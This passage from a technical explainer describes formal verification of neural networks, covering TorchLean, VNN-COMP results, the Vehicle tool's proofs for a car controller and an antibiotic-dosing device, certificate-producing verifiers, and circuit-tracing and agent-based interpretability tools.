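| Affine bounds in Lean, slopes from outside | 6 | 14.21 s |
| α-CROWN outside Lean, ordinary processor | 13 | 8.39 s |
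| α-CROWN outside Lean, GPU | 13 | 7.67 s |

The outside verifier proved more than twice as many properties in less time. Its 13 results count as TorchLean results only if it exports certificates and Lean checks them. With the imported slopes, the Lean run was faster but proved no more properties, so George and colleagues expect further progress to require better bounds on the intermediate steps, or case splitting.

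This test also relied on two things that TorchLean is meant to make unnecessary. A Python script translated the ONNX files into a format Lean could read, and the checker used Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers, which the trusted part of Lean cannot reason about. The results are therefore the output of a checking program run in Lean, which is weaker than a theorem that Lean's proof checker has accepted.

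A second experiment used a much simpler digit classifier, with 64 inputs, 10 outputs and 650 weights and constants. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly. For 318 images, Lean confirmed that no change of up to 0.02 in each input could alter the answer. To do this, it checked that the chosen digit's lowest possible score was above every other digit's highest possible score. Each check took 0.032 milliseconds on average. This classifier has no ReLUs, so the experiment avoids the main difficulty of verification, but it tests the process of getting from a network to a checked claim.

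The third experiment shows how much exact floating-point arithmetic can slow a computation. It involved a neural controller and a neural Lyapunov function, each with layers 100 units wide. One stage searches for states in which the Lyapunov condition fails. PyTorch completed a small version of this search in about 0.015 seconds. TorchLean took about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long, because it used a Lean model of 32-bit arithmetic that reproduces every bit. The PyTorch search found nine suspicious states among ten candidates, while the TorchLean search found seven. TorchLean also proved an upper limit of about 0.187 on the training loss in a small region. Since a positive loss marks a possible violation, that limit does not prove that the controller is stable.

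George and colleagues also bounded how far networks trained to satisfy physical equations can violate them. For the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow, they calculated intervals for the network's output and its first and second derivatives, then combined these intervals to get the bound. They used a separate method for the second derivatives because the backpropagation theorem covers only first derivatives.

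### A collection of bugs

The library includes a "Bug Zoo", a set of small tests for mistakes that make a network compute the wrong thing without crashing. One concerns broadcasting, which stretches a small tensor to fit a larger one. Suppose a network scores each of ten images for ten possible digits, then adds a correction for each digit. If the programmer stretches the corrections in the wrong direction, the program adds the first correction to every score of the first image instead of to the first digit's score for every image. The result is a ten-by-ten table either way, so the program still runs. In TorchLean, the programmer has to write stretching as a separate operation, and a theorem can state what it should do.

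Another test involves a language model whose mask is wrong. If the mask gives the model access to the word it is supposed to predict, the model will do extremely well in training and badly in use. With a correct mask, changing later words must not change earlier outputs. People can test or prove this precise property without understanding how the model predicts anything.

A third bug comes from overflow. The logarithm of e^100 + e^100 is about 100.7, but e^100 is too large for a 32-bit float, so a direct calculation gives infinity. If the program first factors out e^100 and computes 100 + log(1 + 1), it gets the right answer. The two formulas are equal over the real numbers, so telling them apart requires a model of floating-point arithmetic.

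Other tests cover mismatched word tables, incorrect padding and outputs that depend on the other examples in the batch. George and colleagues kept the examples small to isolate each mistake. Measuring how useful such checks are in practice would require running them on many real projects and counting the bugs they catch that ordinary tests missed.

### What remains unproved

The largest gap in TorchLean is GPU code. TorchLean can call fast GPU programs, called kernels, for operations such as matrix multiplication, but Lean does not check them. George and colleagues assume that each kernel agrees with its definition in Lean, which they can test but have not proved. The two can disagree simply because they add numbers in a different order. With a = 1 and b = −10^20, floating-point arithmetic gives 0 for b + (a − b) but 1 for (b − b) + a, and GPU programs often use whichever order is fastest.

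TorchLean includes a theorem that FlashAttention, a fast way of computing the attention step in transformers, equals ordinary attention. It is easy to read too much into this theorem, because the paper's simplified listing defines FlashAttention as ordinary attention, which makes the two equal by definition. George and colleagues state that the theorem is not about any GPU program. It specifies what such a program should compute, but somebody still has to show that a given program computes it.

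A similar gap exists for ordinary processors. George and colleagues proved that their bit-level model gives the same result as calculating exactly and then rounding, as long as no result overflows or is undefined. They did not prove that a particular processor and compiler follow the model. Some processors replace extremely small numbers with 0, and the international standard for floating-point arithmetic largely leaves functions such as the exponential to software libraries, which can give slightly different results. TorchLean can call an outside numerical library to compute strict bounds on these functions, but its guarantees then depend on that library being correct.

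Within Lean, the proofs cover only part of the system. The translation from a user's program into the graph has a correctness proof only for a simple class of programs. Interval bounds have soundness proofs for a selected set of operations, and affine bounds for fewer. Results from outside solvers must be taken on trust unless Lean checks their certificates.

TorchLean therefore narrows the gap between the verified network and the executed one but doesn't close it. Running the network on Lean's bit-level model almost eliminates the gap but is far too slow for most uses. Running it on a GPU is fast enough but relies on the untested or partly tested assumptions above. I think the explicit list of assumptions is already useful because an engineer can work through them one at a time.

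### The reach of current verifiers

The annual competition VNN-COMP is the best guide to what dedicated verifiers attempt. Developers submit networks in ONNX and properties in VNN-LIB, a standard query format, and the organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In July 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools, which were tested on 30 benchmarks containing 3,618 problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). α,β-CROWN, which combines affine bounds with branch and bound on a GPU, won. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second, and PyRAT came third.

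The networks vary enormously in size:

| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 |
| ACAS Xu aircraft advice | 13,000 | 5 |
| Transformers that classify images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

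The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the 18 VGG-16 problems let only one pixel change, so most of the network's ReLUs stay either on or off for every allowed input. A huge image generator can be manageable if it has only five inputs, because a verifier can split the five-dimensional input region into small pieces. The transformers are tiny but still hard, because attention multiplies changing quantities together and straight lines approximate the products poorly. Their designers kept them to two or three layers and simplified the normalisation. The transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and the verifier has 100 seconds to show that changing every colour value by up to 1/255 of its range leaves the answer the same.

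Companies rarely publish the sizes of their strongest language models, but Kimi K2, an openly available model from 2025, has about a trillion weights. That is about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the two transformers. No foreseeable increase in computing power would let current methods handle a model that large, because the computation they need in the worst case grows exponentially.

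The competition also shows why claimed proofs need independent checking. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. If a tool wrongly claims to have proved a property, the error is detected only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, reports some properties as proved when an extensive search finds no counterexample, which its developer acknowledges is not a sound proof. A certificate for every claimed proof would remove the need to rely on other tools to find errors or on the quality of AI-written code.

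Even counterexamples can be doubtful. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples whose inputs missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to meet the conditions exactly, and the organisers recalculate the output with a fixed version of the software that runs ONNX networks. If the output misses its conditions by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the organisers do not count the result against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results on other software.

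Language models are hard to verify because of their size and because a small change is harder to define for a word than for a picture, which looks the same to a person after a tiny change in every pixel. To avoid this problem, the safeNLP benchmark uses a program that turns each sentence into 30 numbers and a network of about 4,000 weights that classifies the sentence from those numbers. A verifier can prove that the classification stays the same throughout a region of those numbers, but someone still has to work out which sentences the region contains.

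## Vehicle: proving the safety of code that contains a neural network

Whenever conventional code calls a network, engineers face the same problem as in safeNLP of connecting the network's numbers to what they stand for. An engineer wants to know that a car stays on the road, but a verifier can only prove facts about the numerical inputs and outputs of the network steering it. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool of the same name that connects those facts to the property the engineer cares about. A person writes one specification of what the network must do, in metres or other meaningful quantities, and the tool translates it for training software, a neural network verifier and a proof assistant.

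### A car in a crosswind

The main example adapts a problem that Boyer, Green and Moore published in 1990. A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide while a wind pushes it sideways. The wind speed can change by at most 1 per time step. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25. A network takes the current and previous readings and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity.

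This neuro-symbolic program has three parts. The world is a model of the wind and the car's motion. The conventional code reads the sensor, remembers the previous reading and adds the network's output to the velocity. The network is the third part. At every step:

- new wind = wind + shift
- new position = position + velocity + new wind
- new reading = new position + sensor error
- new velocity = velocity + controller(new reading, previous reading)

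With a steady wind of 1 and no steering, the car moves 1 metre sideways per step and is off the road after four steps. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road when the network steers it.

Neither a proof assistant nor a neural network verifier can do this alone. A proof assistant can reason about any number of steps but cannot handle large networks. When Daggitt and colleagues wrote, the largest network verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred units. A verifier can handle much larger networks, but it only checks what a network computes and cannot express that a car stays on the road for ever. Other automatic tools follow a network and its surroundings together, step by step. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) report in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* that these tools rarely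 get beyond a few hundred steps.

The solution is to divide the proof. In the proof assistant, a person shows that any controller with a certain property keeps the car on the road. The verifier then shows that this particular network has the property. For the car, with x as the current reading and y as the previous one, the property is:

if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |controller(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

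Teuber and colleagues had earlier divided a proof in the same way, but they joined the two halves on paper, so no program checked that both halves were about the same property.

### Why the car never leaves the road

The car has just moved from about y to about x. If its velocity and the wind stayed the same, it would move the same distance again and arrive at about 2x − y. The controller's output adds to that figure, so the property requires the car's next position, as estimated from the controller's readings, to be less than 1.25 metres from the centre.

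The readings are slightly wrong, so suppose that the car's true position is p and its previous position was q. The sensor errors are e and d, which makes x = p + e and y = q + d. Before the controller acts, velocity plus wind equals p − q, because that is how far the car has just moved. Once the controller has acted, and before the wind changes again, the car is heading for

p + (p − q) + controller(x, y) = (controller(x, y) + 2x − y) − 2e + d.

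The bracketed part is less than 1.25 in size, and the errors contribute at most 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, so the car is heading for a point less than 2 metres from the centre. A wind shift can add at most 1 metre, so the next position is less than 3 metres from the centre, which is still on the road.

The next reading is then below 3.25 in absolute value, so the network's property applies again and the argument repeats. Since the car starts at the centre with no wind, it stays on the road at every later step. The Agda proof uses this kind of induction.

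For example, suppose a gust of 1 pushes the car from 0 to 1, and the sensor reads 1.25. Since 2x − y is 2.5, the network must return a value between −3.75 and −1.25. If it returns −2, the car is heading for 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, and the next gust leaves it somewhere between −1 and 1.

This problem doesn't need a neural network, because the formula y − 2x satisfies the property with 1.25 to spare on both sides. In an earlier paper also called *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) used a controller with over 20,000 units and called its size "complete overkill". The example tests a way of joining proofs, but a harder control problem would test it better.

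### The change of units

Networks train best when their inputs lie in a standard range, so the code converts each reading from metres, between −4 and 4, to a number between 0 and 1:

network input = (reading + 4)/8

A reading of 3 metres becomes 0.875. The proof about the road uses metres, while the verifier's proof uses the converted numbers. The embedding gap is the lack of a practical way to connect the two proofs.

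With two inputs, an engineer could convert the property by hand, but could easily make a mistake. If the code divided by 6 instead of 8, a reading of 3 metres would become about 1.17, but the verifier's proof only covers inputs up to about 0.91. An image network can have tens of thousands of inputs, and writing out the converted property for all of them in a proof assistant is impractical. A verifier can't do the conversion either, because it was not designed for arbitrary conversion code or for quantities that come in separate categories.

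### One specification, three translations

A Vehicle specification declares the network's inputs and outputs, defines the conversion, and states the property in metres. For the car, the last line is

`safe = forall x . safeInput x => safeOutput x`

where the two named conditions contain the limits of 3.25 and 1.25.

The first translation is for training, because a network that learns only from data often fails to satisfy such a property. Vehicle turns the property into a penalty that measures how badly the network violates it. In a simple version, the penalty is the amount over the limit. With readings of 2 and 1, 2x − y is 3. If the network returns −1, the total is 2, which is 0.75 over the limit. The penalty is therefore 0.75, and training adjusts the weights to lower the output.

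More complicated properties need rules for combining penalties. In one scheme from Daggitt (2026), *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, a penalty of 0 means true and 1 means false. "A or B" gets the product of the two penalties, and "A and B" gets their sum minus their product. If A has a penalty of 0.5, then "A and A" has a penalty of 0.75, even though it means the same as A. Researchers are still studying which rules of logic to give up to make training easier.

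A low penalty on sampled inputs does not prove the property for all inputs, so a second translation produces queries for the verifier Marabou. A query describes a violation, and Marabou searches for an input that fits it. The car can violate its limit in two directions, which gives two queries. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in the published version of *Vehicle*, print both of them:

| In the specification | In the queries |
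|---|---|
| current reading from −3.25 to 3.25 | x0 from 0.09375 to 0.90625 |
| previous reading from −3.25 to 3.25 | x1 from 0.09375 to 0.90625 |
| output + 2 × current − previous ≥ 1.25 | y0 + 16·x0 − 8·x1 ≥ 5.25 |
| output + 2 × current − previous ≤ −1.25 | y0 + 16·x0 − 8·x1 ≤ 2.75 |

Both queries contain the first two rows, and each contains one of the last two. If neither query has a solution, the network has the property. If Marabou finds a solution, Vehicle converts it back, so the user sees readings of 3 and 0 metres instead of 0.875 and 0.5. Vehicle can't prove anything that Marabou can't. Marabou accepts only linear conditions, so a specification that multiplies two inputs produces an error message that shows where the problem is.

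The third translation is a file for the proof assistant. It declares the network as a function with unknown contents and states the property as a lemma, which the proof about the road can use. Marabou took about 20 seconds to verify the 20,000-unit controller on a laptop, but Agda users may recheck their files several times a minute, so Vehicle stores Marabou's answer with a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file. If someone retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and Agda rejects the proof.

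The fingerprint guards against changes to the network, but not to the lemma. In the 2022 version, a user could edit the generated Agda file to state a stronger lemma, and Vehicle would not detect the change.

### Four proof assistants

At first Vehicle worked only with Agda. In the 2026 paper, Daggitt and colleagues added Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra, an industrial proof system that several financial firms use, and proved the car safe in all four. Each system needed fewer than 1,000 lines of code in Vehicle's compiler, plus a supporting library. All four share the same code, about 64,000 lines, for connecting Vehicle to training software and verifiers.

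Proof assistants such as Agda distinguish conditions that a program can compute from statements that someone has to prove. A program can compute whether x is at most 0, but "for every x, the network's output is at least 0" needs a proof. People who train networks rarely know this distinction, so the Vehicle language doesn't have it. The compiler works out which kind each expression must be, and makes two versions of any definition that is used as both.

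The four systems also treat Marabou's answer differently. The network's property becomes an axiom in Rocq and Imandra but an assumption in Isabelle, where the final theorem is that the car is safe if the network has the property. This is more cautious, because a false assumption affects only the theorems that depend on it, while a false axiom could be used to prove anything in the project.

Vehicle keeps the network outside the proof assistant, whereas TorchLean brings it inside. Daggitt and colleagues consider TorchLean's approach impractical for realistic networks, because PyTorch has about 3,500 operations and the earlier attempts they cite to represent trained networks in proof assistants supported three. They also want to use existing training software and run the network on specialised chips. The drawback of Vehicle's approach is that users can't prove anything about the inside of the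 network and can only use the properties that the verifier has established.

### A device that gives an antibiotic

The second example in the 2026 paper is a device that gives patients the antibiotic vancomycin. A network calculates each dose from the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The concentration must never exceed a safe limit. It changes continuously, so the proof has to cover every moment, not just when the device gives a dose.

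In the model, a dose D produces the following concentration after time t:

C(D, t) = D·kₐ/(V(kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

Here V is the volume of blood, kₐ is the rate at which the blood absorbs the drug, and kₑ is the rate at which the body eliminates it. The concentration rises to a peak and then falls. Daggitt and colleagues require the time between doses to be at least as long as the time to the peak. Whenever the device gives a new dose, the drug left over from earlier doses is therefore already declining. The total can never exceed the concentration at that moment plus the new dose's own peak, so the network needs this property:

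current concentration + peak of the new dose ≤ safe limit

The example uses kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10 and a concentration limit of 30, without giving units. With these values, the concentration from a dose D peaks at about 0.0415·D. If a patient's concentration is 20, the network may output any dose up to about 240, since a dose of 240 adds about 10 at its peak. Induction over the doses extends the guarantee to the whole treatment.

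The network has layers of 128 and 64 ReLU units, and about 9,000 weights. Daggitt and colleagues trained it with Vehicle's penalty and verified it with Marabou. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long and uses about 200 items from existing mathematical libraries, mostly about algebra, derivatives and limits. The team had to add a theorem about differentiating the maximum of two functions. They believe this is the first proof in a general-purpose proof assistant that a continuously changing system with a neural controller stays safe forever. They do not report how many hours the proof took.

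The properties that Marabou proved differ slightly from the one above. To prove that a sum is at most 30, a verifier has to search for sums strictly above 30, and Marabou has limited support for strict inequalities. Daggitt and colleagues therefore used three properties:

- If the concentration is at most 29.7, the sum stays below 30.
- If the concentration is between 29.7 and 30, the dose is below 0.001.
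- Every dose is greater than 0.

At a concentration of exactly 30, any positive dose makes the sum exceed 30, though by no more than about 0.00004. The three properties, as printed in the paper's appendix, therefore do not imply the condition in the Rocq theorem. The excess has no medical importance, and a small safety margin should repair the argument. Anyone who tried to derive the condition from the properties in Rocq would discover the problem.

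A network that always gave a dose of 0.0005 would satisfy all three properties but leave the patient's infection untreated. The specification has the same kind of omission as the sorting specification that accepted an empty list. Daggitt and colleagues trained the network to show that the specification can be satisfied, and did not measure how well the network treats patients.

### What the guarantees depend on

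Both proofs are about models of the world. The car is modelled as a point, so a real car whose centre was 2.9 metres from the middle of the road would have two wheels off the road. In the model, the wind and the car's sideways velocity can also grow without limit. If the wind shifted by 1 in the same direction a hundred times, the car would have to steer sideways at about 100 metres per step to stay where it was.

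The medical model treats the body as a single container of blood and assumes that the device knows the concentration exactly. Marabou's result applies only to the chosen values of kₐ, kₑ and V, so each patient with different values needs a new verification. These values can also change during treatment. If a patient's kidneys began to fail and kₑ dropped to 1, a dose of 240 would peak at about 15.6 instead of 10. The bound for a patient at 20 would rise to about 35.6, and the proof would no longer rule out an overdose. The verified ranges exclude anyone under 18 or over 100 kilograms, so the surrounding code has to refuse such patients or refer them to a doctor.

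One network has two inputs and the other has five, and an expert can state the safety condition for each exactly. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that Vehicle is hard to apply to vision and language tasks, which usually lack such exact conditions.

Training towards a property may also make a network worse at its main task. Suppose the car should pass through a waypoint 2.5 metres from the centre. The safety property requires the controller to aim within 1.25 metres of the centre at every step, so it can't aim for the waypoint without violating the property. A less strict property might allow both, but someone would have to find it and prove that it still keeps the car on the road. The Vehicle papers do not measure how much accuracy a network loses through such training. Researchers could measure this by training the same network with and without the penalty and comparing the results on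 the main task.

The guarantees also depend on Vehicle translating the specification correctly. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the training penalty and the Marabou queries match the specification, but they had no such proof for the export to proof assistants. The 2026 paper gives a short pen-and-paper argument for part of that step. However, the Rocq file in its appendix seems to contain an error. It converts a reading x to x + 4/8, whereas the Agda file correctly uses (x + 4)/8. Because Rocq divides before it adds, a reading of 3 metres becomes 3.5 instead of 0.875. The axiom in that file would then cover inputs between −2.75 and 3.75, most of which Marabou never examined. This may only be a misprint, but a missing pair of brackets can reopen the embedding gap.

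### Making the verifier prove its answer

The remaining weakness is that the proof assistant accepts Marabou's answer without a proof. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes verifying a mature verifier directly as close to infeasible. The alternative is for the verifier to supply a certificate with each answer.

If a property is false, a counterexample is enough. If it is true, the certificate has to rule out a violation in every case of the verifier's search. Take the maximum network again, with a and b at most 1, and a claim that the output y can never reach 1.1. In the case a ≥ b, the network's equations are

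z = a − b, r = z and y = b + r.

Adding them gives y = a, which contradicts y = 1.1 because a is at most 1. The other case works the same way.

For larger networks, the verifier has to find a multiplier for each equation so that the multiplied equations add up to a contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions cannot all be true. Finding them takes a search, but a program can check them just by multiplying, adding and comparing.

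*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added such evidence to Marabou and tested it on 113 properties of ACAS Xu. The checker rejected the multipliers for 77 cases within these proofs, probably because of rounding errors. The checker was itself part of Marabou, as Cordeiro and colleagues note. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a replacement that avoids floating-point numbers and has a machine-checked proof of its central method. But according to Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, the replacement is limited to small networks because it does not support some basic optimisations that verifiers use.

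PICID is a newer verifier built on Marabou. It writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for logic solvers, so other people's checkers can read them. Isac and colleagues checked the proofs with Carcara, which calculates with exact numbers and has far less code than PICID, though nobody has formally verified it. More than 99% of the proofs passed. PICID gave a wrong answer to one problem, but its proof showed which steps might have caused the error, whereas an ordinary verifier would have given the user only the wrong answer.

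PICID's proofs do not cover its first stage, which simplifies the network and the property before the search begins. If that simplification is wrong, the proof can be valid but about the wrong problem. PICID also supports only ReLU networks so far.

Producing proofs also makes verification slower. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the proofs use a lot of memory and that verifiers must switch off some optimisations to produce them. It proposes proving the property for a simplified network and proving that the result carries over to the original. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) is about making the proofs smaller, and PICID already removes intermediate results that the final contradiction does not use.

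Vehicle does not use any of these proofs yet. Isabelle would be a good place to start, because the network's property is already an assumption there that an imported proof could replace. Isabelle would then need a definition of the actual network, which brings back the problem of size. With about 9,000 weights, the antibiotic network is only a little larger than the largest networks people had verified entirely inside proof assistants, and it uses only ReLUs. It would be a good first test of whether a proof assistant can check the whole argument, including the verifier's part.

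## Circuit-tracing tools and AI agents that investigate networks

Marabou can prove that the antibiotic network never gives too large a dose, but the proof doesn't explain how the network chooses a dose. A programmer can find out how ordinary code reaches a result with a debugger, which pauses the program at any line, displays its variables and lets the programmer change one before continuing. The closest equivalent for a language model is circuit tracing, which researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in March 2025. Circuit tracing produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led from one prompt to one output.

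### From a prompt to a graph

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its attention layers move information between token positions, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information at each position. Single MLP units rarely have one clear meaning, so *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces the MLP layers with a substitute that is easier to label.

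The substitute is a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike Goodfire's sparse autoencoder, which only rewrites activations, a transcoder imitates what a layer does, so it has to turn the same inputs into nearly the same outputs. "Cross-layer" means that each feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty.

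The reconstruction error measures how far the substitute's outputs are from the real ones. The penalty grows with the number and strength of the active features, so most features stay at zero. λ sets the penalty's weight. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

A substitute never matches the original model exactly, and its errors build up from layer to layer. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes, which supply whatever the substitute missed at each layer and position. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed. The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but not necessarily on others.

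One feature's direct influence on another is then its activation multiplied by a weight. For example, a "Dallas" feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 towards a "Texas" feature contributes 1.5. With another 0.4 from a "state" feature and −0.2 from an error node, the "Texas" feature receives 1.7 in total, and it becomes active if that is above its threshold. Each contribution is an arrow in the graph.

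Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the software prunes the graph. It converts each node's inputs into shares that add up to 100%, then multiplies the shares along every path to the output. If 50% of the input to "say Austin" comes from "Texas", and 40% of the input to "Texas" comes from "Dallas", this path gives "Dallas" a 20% influence on "say Austin". The software adds up each node's influence over all paths and removes the nodes with the least. For one prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes, while lighter pruning left 236.

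People then label the remaining features by looking at the texts that activate each feature and the words it makes more likely. They also merge features that play the same role. For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the name "The National Digital Analytics Group" and had it complete the acronym. Three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three as one.

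### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have memorised this answer or identified the state first. In the attribution graph for this prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and both paths lead to "say Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that skips the state, so the model seems to use both methods.

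To test this account, the researchers inhibited groups of features in the original model by setting them to negative multiples of their usual values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited "say a capital" instead, the model produced words that were not capitals.

They then traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of "California" features. When they inhibited "Texas" and activated "California" in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". A programmer could do much the same in a debugger by pausing the program after it looks up the state and changing the variable from Texas to California.

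When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features estimate the size of the sum while others work out its last digit. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The 8 could come from adding 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 of 59 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The attribution graph correctly separated the last digit from the size of the sum, but assuming that the model adds the remaining digit to itself did not reliably predict the answer.

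### The open tools in 2026

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for tracing models whose weights are public. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain that researchers previously had to combine several complicated libraries. With their library, a user chooses a model that already has transcoders, enters a prompt and opens the resulting graph in a browser. The user can then inspect, label and group features, and change their values to see how the output changes.

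Neuronpedia, an open-source website created by Johnny Lin, offers the same kind of graph without requiring programming. In November 2026 its users could also search more than 50 million features and similar directions by the meaning of their labels, or enter a text to see which respond most strongly. They could "steer" a model by strengthening a feature, then compare its answers before and after. Other software can call these functions directly, so AI agents can use them too.

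The original graphs have a large gap because they take the attention patterns as given. For example, a model completes the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". The graph doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed the earlier "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues found that this gap made their graphs essentially useless for many prompts.

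Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to explain attention by pairs of features, one at the position that receives information and one at the position that supplies it. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that in April 2026 Neuronpedia added a related method from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. At launch, it worked on Qwen3-1.7B, which has about 1.7 billion weights and is small by 2026 standards.

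Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists later additions, including a browser for more than 36,000 attention heads (the separate units of attention layers) in 37 models, and natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations directly into text. Tracing requires access to the weights, so outsiders can't use any of these tools on Claude.

### Labels written by language models

Nobody can label 50 million features by hand, so a language model writes a short label for each one from examples of text in which the feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from these labels but generally found human-written ones more reliable.

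The quality of the labels depends on what the labelling model receives. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, added the words that each feature makes more likely, which helped to identify features like "say Austin". When Neuronpedia labelled an OpenAI network trained only on Python code, its usual method produced vague labels such as "snippets of code". A version of the method written for Python gave more useful labels, such as "for loop and its iterable".

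People also mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues thought one arithmetic feature meant "the sum ends in 5", but it was active only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. The example texts fitted both labels. Sums of two numbers below 100 have only 10,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could check them all. They point out that this is impossible for vaguer features, such as the dozens of slightly different ones for refusing a request.

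A label can also give the false impression that a single feature accounts for a behavior. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no "say 'during'" feature that was active on all twelve. A simple behavior in a network may be spread over many features that each cover some of the cases, unlike a function in a program, which has one definition that a reader can look up.

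In a project that Lin and colleagues describe, Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim study individual weights in OpenAI's Python network, which has unusually few connections. They ask whether someone could write a short program that correctly predicts when a given weight matters. This is a stricter standard than finding a plausible phrase, because the program can be run on new text and proved wrong.

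Grouping features also takes time. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* began with several days of annotating the Dallas graph by hand. The automatic method developed afterward runs related prompts and compares how the features respond to each. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares interventions on the resulting groups with interventions on the same number of randomly chosen features from the same layers. Without this control, a group could seem important simply because changing that many features disrupts the model.

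### Agents that run experiments

A labelling model works only from the examples it receives. In 2024, researchers at MIT and elsewhere introduced MAIA, an agent that designed its own experiments on a network and revised its hypotheses based on the results. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a newer agent that proposes competing explanations of a feature and writes prompts to test them. For the arithmetic feature, a good test would be 27 + 38. The sum ends in 5, but neither number ends in 6 or 9, so the feature should be active only if it responds to any sum ending in 5, as the wrong label implies. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that the agent's explanations are better than those a language model gives in a single attempt.

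To measure how often such agents are right, researchers need networks whose workings they know. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent called HyVE on 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. In one network, for example, an MLP layer detects the letter x and an attention head then computes what fraction of the letters so far are x. HyVE receives five examples of inputs and outputs and a list of the components that matter. For each component, it makes observations, proposes a role and tests the proposal by changing the component's activity. It can try up to three hypotheses for each.

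HyVE had to assign each of 163 components to one of five roles and describe each network's overall task. Khan and colleagues also tried it on ten components of Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, as it added three numbers:

| Model running HyVE | Correct roles | Correct tasks | Code that ran without errors | Correct descriptions in Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
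| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | not tested |

The role scores look better than they are, because 72 of the 163 components have the same role, so an agent that always chose it would score 44%. HyVE's written descriptions of components scored at most 0.59 out of 1. Gemini was the best at identifying tasks in the small networks but the worst on Llama, where it often mistook signals that only accompanied the answer for causes of it. This suggests that success on small artificial networks may not carry over to real ones, though one circuit in one model is little evidence.

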